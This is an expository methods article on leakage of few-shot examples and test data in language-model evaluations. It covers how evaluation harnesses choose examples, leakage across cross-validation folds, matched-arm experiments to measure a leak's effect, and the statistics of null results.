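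Selection had also made it look as if methods were improving. ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method, had a published average of 77.3 on eight language tasks, against 76.8 for the older iPET. Its developers had used validation examples to choose its settings. When Perez and colleagues chose two of those settings by cross-validation on 32 training examples, ADAPET averaged 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 for an average choice of settings. Comparing this result with iPET's puts ADAPET at a disadvantage, because they didn't apply the same restriction to iPET.

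Even a zero-shot result can depend on how prompts were selected. Perez and colleagues noticed in the code for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, that its developers had tuned its prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images before reporting zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. The developers reported a 5% gain from tuning the prompts.

These models are old, so the gaps may differ in size for current ones, but the recommendations are still useful. Researchers should report every prompt they considered and how they chose among them, count every example that informed any decision, and ideally run the final test once. They also shouldn't reuse settings that someone else tuned on the same benchmark.

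Unlike the experiments by Perez and colleagues, a study of held-out categories usually has plenty of labelled data from permitted categories. In the invented study, the researchers could choose the example set with the best scores on law, history and the other permitted subjects. That set may not be the best for medicine, but choosing it uses no medicine data.

Hashes can't prevent selection leaks. Researchers could freeze a set, get a poor score on medicine, replace two examples and freeze the new set. Every hash would match and every automated test would pass. To make such replacements visible, they need a dated log of every frozen version and every held-out run, including the abandoned ones.

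### How evaluation programs choose examples

Evaluation programs differ in whether they fix the examples by default. AISBench's documentation describes a method that uses the same training examples for every test item, and calls it the most common way to run few-shot tests. EleutherAI's harness normally draws examples at random for each item. It starts the draws from a fixed seed, a number that makes a random sequence repeatable, and saves the seed with the results, according to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*. An identical run should therefore use the same examples. But testing only some of the items can change which examples each one gets, because the program draws examples in sequence.

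The harness doesn't always keep a test item out of its own prompt. The code in EleutherAI's *Task Class* excludes the item only if the settings name the same part of the dataset for the examples and for the test:

| Source of the examples | Source of the test items | Does the code exclude the test item? |
|---|---|---|
| Training part | Test part | No, but the item shouldn't be there |
| Test part, named in the settings | Test part | Yes |
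| Validation part, named in the settings | Validation part, because the settings name no test part | No |
| Test part, because the settings name no source and there is no other data | Test part | No, but the program logs a warning |

In the two unsafe cases, the effect depends on the size of the dataset. If the program draws eight examples at random from $n$ items, the chance that a test item appears in its own prompt is $8/n$. This chance is 8% for 100 items but 0.8% for 1,000 items, where it could raise accuracy by at most 0.8 points.

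If medicine is the held-out category, excluding only the test item does little to prevent leakage, because every other medicine question stays in the example pool. EleutherAI's *TaskConfig* describes a setting that applies a researcher's own function to the pool before sampling, and that function could remove whole categories.

It also describes three ways to fix the examples: taking the first few items, listing the positions of chosen items, or writing the examples into the settings file. The first two depend on the order of the dataset, so a new version of the data can change the examples without stopping the run. If the settings also name a part of the dataset as a source, the harness ignores the written examples and draws from that part, with only a warning. A researcher who copies a template could inherit such a source without noticing. EleutherAI's *Your First Task* gives a command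 that prints some of the prompts, which would reveal the problem.

The harness can also store finished prompts to save time, although this is off by default. It identifies them by details such as the task's name, the number of examples and the chat settings, but not by the examples themselves or the random seed. If the researchers replaced the valerian question but kept the task's name, the harness could load the old prompts and send the valerian question again. To prevent this, they would have to rebuild the stored prompts.

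In FlexEval, another evaluation program, SB Intuitions' *FewShotGenerator* checks for leaks by comparing randomly drawn examples with the test item. If three draws in a row contain the test item's input, the program stops with a data leak error. The check catches only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded question. FlexEval turns the check off for fixed examples, presumably because drawing again would return the same set. Anyone who freezes a set there needs to compare it with the test items beforehand.

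### A separate set for each fold

Some studies hold out each group in turn, and each round is called a fold. An example set that is clean in one fold may leak in another, because the held-out group has changed.

The study of surgeons' conversations by Modenesi and colleagues shows how stored predictions can hide this problem. They divided the recordings into 7,566 segments and looked for 12 behaviours, such as explaining a risk or checking that the family had understood. They compared three methods: prompting the language model Qwen 2.5 32B, training a small classifier on labelled segments, and training a combiner to weigh the two. They used 19 folds, each holding out one patient.

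One version gave the language model four labelled examples, chosen by a fixed rule that favoured rare behaviours. Its prompts excluded examples from the patient under test, but labels from held-out patients could still reach the combiner's training data, because the researchers had run the language model only once, before dividing the data into folds, and stored its predictions for the combiner to use.

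Let $E(q)$ be the patients who supplied examples for the prompt about patient $q$. If the language model works alone, its test is clean when

$$q \notin E(q)$$

When patient $h$ is held out and a combiner learns from predictions about the other patients, a clean test also requires

$$h \notin E(q) \quad \text{for every training patient } q$$

The stored predictions met the first condition for every patient but broke the second in 3 of the 19 folds. A check of the final prompt would have missed these violations, because the prompt about $h$ contained no example from $h$.

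Modenesi and colleagues didn't estimate the effect on the scores because their leaks interact and the affected versions don't produce directly comparable predictions. In their main comparison, they gave the language model no examples and measured agreement with the human labels by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model scored 0.139, the classifier 0.227 and the combination 0.242. The study is good evidence that this kind of leak occurs in practice, but it doesn't show whether the leak changes the scores much.

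Their remedy is to generate the examples, and every stored output that depends on them, inside each fold. Each fold then has its own frozen set, hash and stored predictions. Data from patients who supply a fold's examples shouldn't also be used to train its combiner, because the language model would have seen some of those patients' labels and would look more reliable than it is.

Repeating all the predictions in every fold would take 19 × 7,566 ≈ 144,000 model calls instead of 7,566. The program can avoid many of these calls by caching each prediction under a hash of its full prompt and the model's version. Changing the examples in a prompt changes its hash, so the program reuses a prediction only when the prompt and model version are the same. Only prompts that contained an example from the held-out patient would need new predictions.

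The invented study would face the same problem if the researchers held out each of its twelve subjects in turn. The law example is harmless when medicine is held out but becomes a leak when law is held out. The stored history and cookery rows that the teacher generated with that example in its prompt also become leaks, even if none of them mentions law. The researchers could freeze a new set for each subject and generate new rows with the teacher. Or they could take all their examples from a thirteenth subject that they never test, such as chess, provided it is far enough from the other twelve. One frozen set would then work whichever subject is held out, and the researchers could reuse the teacher's rows after removing those on that subject.

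## Measuring how much a leak changed a result

Suppose the researchers in the invented study discover the valerian question after training the student and testing it on medicine. They can't tell from the score alone whether the leak raised it, lowered it or had no effect. They face a similar problem if they find no leak but their tests are too weak to exclude one, since even if 300 rows are clean, about 1% of the training data could still contain leaks. In both cases they can repeat the study with and without a leak, keeping everything else the same, and compare the scores.

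### An experiment with matched arms

Each arm of the experiment is one version of the study. The teacher gets the same three examples in every arm, and only the fourth part of its prompt changes. All arms use the same number of rows, the same training settings and the same test questions. Each arm has several students, trained with different random seeds. The calibration errors below are made up.

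| Arm | Fourth part of the teacher's prompt | ECE on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The question about a rose variety, with 60% confidence | 0.18 |
| Suspect | The valerian question | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | Neutral text as long as the valerian question | 0.20 |
| Low dose | An openly medical question in 1% of requests, the rose question in the rest | 0.17 |
| Medium dose | The medical question in 10% of requests | 0.14 |
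| High dose | The medical question in every request | 0.10 |

The differences between arms estimate different things:

- **Suspect minus clean** (−0.05) estimates what the valerian question changed. Here it made the student look better calibrated.
- **Clean minus irrelevant** (−0.02) estimates what an ordinary fourth example contributes.
- **Suspect minus irrelevant** (−0.07) combines those two effects, so it would overstate the leak.
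- **Each dose minus clean** estimates the effect of an unmistakable leak of known size. If even the high dose changes nothing, the experiment may be unable to detect leaks at all.

The valerian and rose questions also differ in ways unrelated to medicine. Using several clean replacements, all with 60% confidence, would show how much the score varies from one harmless example to another. If the suspect arm also improves calibration on astronomy by 0.05, the medical content probably isn't the cause.

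If the tests found no leak but can't rule one out, there is no suspect arm, so the researchers can plant leaks at the highest rate consistent with the test results, for example by replacing 100 of the 10,000 training rows with disguised medicine questions. If the score barely moves, undetected leaks of that kind are unlikely to explain the result.

### Choosing the irrelevant text

The irrelevant arm is included because any extra text can affect a model, regardless of content. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer prompts lower accuracy even when the added text is minimally distracting or not distracting at all.

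The kind of added text seems to matter more than the amount. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested a small Qwen model on the MMLU benchmark. The model scored 59.1% with no added text, 57.5% when neutral text padded the prompt to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when the padding was blank space. In a separate test of fact lookup, the most harmful additions were statements in the same format as the fact the model needed, especially those giving a competing answer. The irrelevant text should therefore consist of ordinary sentences that don't look like a worked question and answer.

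Few-shot examples are usually much shorter than this. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) found no substantial change when irrelevant text lengthened each item from about 136 tokens to 326. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant passages lowered a model's score for the right answer, but the effect levelled off at around 50 tokens. Matching the length exactly is probably less important than including the arm at all. However, all four papers studied models answering questions, not teachers writing training data.

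### Leaks in the tested model's own prompt

If the leak is in the tested model's own prompt and affects only some of the test questions, a simple formula describes its effect. Let $p$ be the share of test questions whose prompts leak:

$$\text{observed accuracy} = (1-p) \times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{leaked accuracy}$$

With $p = 0.1$, a clean accuracy of 0.40 and a leaked accuracy of 0.90, the observed accuracy is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45, so the leak added five points. Researchers who know the observed score can rearrange the formula to recover the clean one:

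$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\text{observed accuracy} - p \times \text{leaked accuracy}}{1-p}$$

Evaluators have to measure accuracy on the leaked questions, because it may be far from 100%. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that models often got leaked questions wrong, and that removing those questions even raised some models' scores. If evaluators can't measure this accuracy, the formula still gives upper and lower limits for the clean accuracy. With an observed score of 0.45 and a leaked share of $p = 0.1$, the clean accuracy must lie between 0.39 (if the model got every leaked question right) and 0.50 (if it got them all wrong).

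The formula assumes that the leaks fell on questions of ordinary difficulty. A selector such as Cover-LS breaks this assumption, because it picks examples to suit each question.

It also works only for scores that are averages over questions, which the ECE isn't. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 200 questions. It gets 60 of the 100 questions with clean prompts right, and all 100 of those with leaking prompts. The ECE is 0.20 in each group, but over all 200 questions it is zero, because 80% of the answers are right. The researchers would have to calculate the ECE from the clean questions alone.

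### Why the formula fails for a trained student

When the leak is in the training data, the share of leaking rows can't be used as $p$. The leaking rows helped to set the student's weights, and the student uses the same weights to answer every question, so any of its answers could be affected.

An experiment on unwanted habits shows how badly the formula can fail. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to show an unwanted trait, such as writing entirely in capitals, only on request. In about three quarters of the training examples, the prompt asked for the unwanted trait and the answer combined it with a wanted one, such as writing in French. In the rest, the prompt didn't ask for the unwanted trait and the answer showed only the wanted one.

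The researchers then contaminated the clean part by swapping some of its answers for versions with the unwanted trait. At the lowest level of contamination, they swapped the answers in 60 of about 5,000 training examples, or 1.2%. If $p$ were 0.012, the unwanted behaviour could rise by at most 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by an average of 7.3 points across six pairs of traits. The models were already learning the unwanted trait from the other examples, so the swapped answers only had to teach them to show it without being asked. A leak might have less effect on a student that had to learn something new.

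Comparing leaked and unleaked test questions within one model can also give wrong results. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic practice. In one arm, they added half of a bank of 120 test questions to the training data. They measured how much better each model did on the original wording of the questions than on rewritten versions.

| Comparison | SmolLM2-360M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
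|---|---|---|
| Students with the leak minus students with clean practice | +2.0 points (0.6 to 3.4) | +4.3 points (−1.8 to 10.4) |
| Leaked minus unleaked questions, within the students with the leak | −0.5 points | +1.8 points |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. In SmolLM2, the leak had a clear effect, but the effect was equally large on questions that hadn't leaked, so it was visible only in the comparison with separately trained clean students.

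Rewording the test questions doesn't isolate the effect of a leak either. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene leaked a hundred questions to each of four models. Compared with unleaked questions, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording, but it also rose by 19 points on paraphrases that had not been leaked. Comparing the original questions with their paraphrases would have shown only six of those 25 points.

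### Leaking each item to one of two students

A crossover design scores the same items with and without the leak, so differences in item difficulty don't bias the comparison. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) created 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four possible values for a missing setting. The correct value was an invented private fact, so a model that hadn't seen it could only guess. Singh trained two adapters for each model and programming language. Each adapter learned the facts for a different half of the tasks, so every task was leaked to one adapter and not the other.

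| Model and task | Without the leak | With the leak | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) |

Without the leak, the scores match the 25% expected from guessing, which is good evidence that the facts reached the models only through training. Each fact appeared 64 times in the training data, yet accuracy never exceeded 36%. The effect persisted when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or renamed their tables and fields (2.8 to 5.6 points).

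Singh trained only one adapter for each half, so the narrow intervals describe variation between tasks, not between training runs. Each adapter also learned hundreds of facts at once, and these may have interfered with one another. The results therefore estimate the effect of the whole set of leaks, not of a single leak.

In the invented study, one teacher could receive a medicine example and another an astronomy example. Each subject would then have one student with its leak and one without. But a medicine example might also change how a student answers astronomy questions, which would distort the comparison. The researchers would therefore still need a third student with neither leak.

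### Removing a category from the training data

Researchers who suspect that a category has leaked often delete everything related to it and retrain. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *UniDG*, with a generator that draws images of defects, such as scratches on products. Other networks learn to detect defects from these images. The generator's 300,000 training samples contained no images from the test benchmarks, but they included some of the same types of defect. Fan and colleagues removed every overlapping type, which left about 210,000 samples, and retrained the generator.

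The four test scores fell by 2.1, 0.8, 0.66 and 1.72 points. Fan and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 3%, although the losses range from 0.7% to 5.4% of the original scores. They conclude that the generator had learned to draw defects in general and wasn't relying on the overlapping types.

However, the second generator also had 30% less training data. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues cut the data from 300,000 to 200,000 samples without singling out any defect type. The same score fell by 1.12 points, compared with 1.72 before. The two experiments aren't quite comparable, because the separate one used a version of the generator without its final stage of training. Still, the smaller dataset could account for more than half of the loss.

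Removing defect types also makes the data smaller and less varied. If these changes can only lower the score, the total loss is an upper limit on what the overlapping types contributed. This supports Fan and colleagues' conclusion that the contribution was small, but they trained each version only once, so chance could have hidden a larger effect. They could have separated the causes by training another generator after removing 90,000 samples of other defect types. The generator also receives a reference picture of the defect at test time, so even the stricter version tests whether it can copy a new type from an example rather than invent one.

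Dymkiewicz and colleagues used four kinds of training prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. They left out one kind at a time, divided its examples equally among the other three to avoid losing data, and tested the models on new prompts of the missing kind. The table shows the change in unwanted behaviour, in points out of 100.

| Kind left out | Change across all kinds of prompt | Change on new prompts of the missing kind |
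|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompts | +0.5 (−0.2 to 1.2) | +0.8 (−1.5 to 3.2) |
| Unrelated text | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.1) | −0.4 (−2.8 to 2.2) |
| Semantic negations | +1.5 (0.9 to 2.2) | +0.5 (−2.3 to 3.3) |
| Direct negation | +2.0 (1.2 to 2.8) | +2.3 (−0.7 to 5.7) |

Every interval in the last column includes zero, but this doesn't show that a model does just as well on a kind of prompt it never saw in training, because these intervals are three to four times as wide as those in the middle column. Leaving out direct negation had a larger estimated effect on the missing kind than on prompts in general, yet only the general effect was statistically clear. As Dymkiewicz and colleagues say, the unclear results don't show that the missing kinds are redundant. Sharing out the examples also meant that the models saw more of the other three kinds, which could have made up for part of the loss.

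### Effects that aren't proportional to the dose

Measuring the effect of a large leak and scaling it down can underestimate the effect of a small one. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues contaminated 5%, 25% and 50% of the clean examples, unwanted behaviour rose by 7.3, 21.4 and 36.5 points. Scaling down proportionally from the 50% result would have predicted a rise of 3.7 points at 5%, half the measured rise.

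The curve can also bend the other way. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch with between 0 and 3,162 copies of a mathematics test in their training data. Accuracy stayed near zero up to about ten copies, then jumped at around 100. They trained only one model for each combination of size and dose, so the exact position of the jump is uncertain. In the SCAN experiments, accuracy peaked at an intermediate dose. Measuring a leak's effect therefore requires testing several doses, including one close to the suspected leak.

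A more sensitive measure can detect effects of a leak that accuracy misses. Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded the probability that the models assigned to the reference solutions, and a single copy of the test clearly raised it in almost all of them. In the invented study, the researchers could record the student's average stated confidence on medicine questions as well as the ECE. The average might fall from 80% to 78% long before the ECE changed noticeably.

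### Few categories and null results

A study with two held-out subjects has only two observations of how a leak affects a new subject, however many questions it asks. With $K$ subjects, $n$ questions in each and $S$ pairs of students (one from each arm), the variance of the average difference between two arms is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{subject}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{Kn}$$

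where the three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances between subjects, training runs and questions. More questions reduce only the last term.

Suppose a leak lowers the ECE by 0.06 on medicine and by 0.10 on astronomy. The average is 0.08, with a standard error of 0.02. The usual formula, which relies on a normal approximation, gives a 95% interval of 0.08 ± 0.04. With only two observations, the standard error should be multiplied by 12.7 instead of 1.96, so the interval is 0.08 ± 0.25, which is too wide to be of much use for other subjects. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points. Holding out each of the twelve subjects in turn would reduce the multiplier to 2.2. The researchers could also restrict their conclusion to medicine and astronomy, and then the variation between subjects would no longer matter.

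Treating related results as independent also makes intervals too narrow. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) describes a study with five attempts at each of 15 tasks. The study calculated its intervals by resampling whole tasks, which typically made them about 1.5 times as wide as they would have been if it had treated every attempt as independent. The same method works for subjects, although even 15 groups give only approximate intervals.

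Six arms also allow 15 possible comparisons, and one may look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such statistics, re-analysed a public ranking of models. A third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers should choose the main comparison, suspect minus clean, before they see any results.

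If that comparison finds no difference, the leak may have been harmless or the experiment may have been too small. For $n$ students in each arm and a standard deviation of $s$ between students, the smallest effect that an experiment would detect 80% of the time is roughly

$$d \approx 2.8\, s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Opoku and Banahene trained ten students per arm. The standard deviation was 1.6 points for SmolLM2 and 6.1 for Qwen, so the smallest detectable effects were about 2.0 and 7.6 points. This explains why the 2.0-point effect in SmolLM2 was statistically clear and the 4.3-point effect in Qwen wasn't. Detecting the Qwen effect reliably would have taken about 32 students per arm.

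A null result is useful only if its interval is reported. Suppose the researchers decide in advance that a change of 0.02 in the ECE wouldn't affect their conclusion. If the interval for suspect minus clean runs from −0.01 to 0.01, and the high dose had a clear effect, they can treat the leak as negligible. If it runs from −0.08 to 0.06, they still don't know whether the leak changed the ECE enough to matter.

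### When to correct and when to rerun

The right response depends mainly on where the leak was:

| Leak | Response |
|---|---|
| In some of the tested model's prompts | Replace the example and rerun those prompts. If the model is no longer available, correct the accuracy with the formula |
| In all of the tested model's prompts | Rerun the whole test. With $p = 1$, the formula divides by zero |
| In the teacher's prompt | Generate new rows with a clean prompt and train a new student |
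| In the training rows, with a clean teacher's prompt | Delete the leaking rows and train a new student |
| Examples chosen by their held-out scores | Report the average over all the candidate sets, or choose again without those scores and test on new questions |

Exposure in pretraining is the exception, because few researchers can repeat it, so they compare the student with the untrained model instead.

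A correction is rarely useful for a trained student, because estimating the effect of the leak requires training clean students, and their score is already the result the researchers wanted. The researchers can report that score, along with the original score and the reason for the change.

If the original student was too expensive to train again, researchers can estimate the leak's effect by running the arms with a smaller model. It is safer to publish the original score as contaminated and give this estimate separately than to subtract the estimate from the score. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from the same number of copies of the test, so a correction based on a smaller model could be too small.
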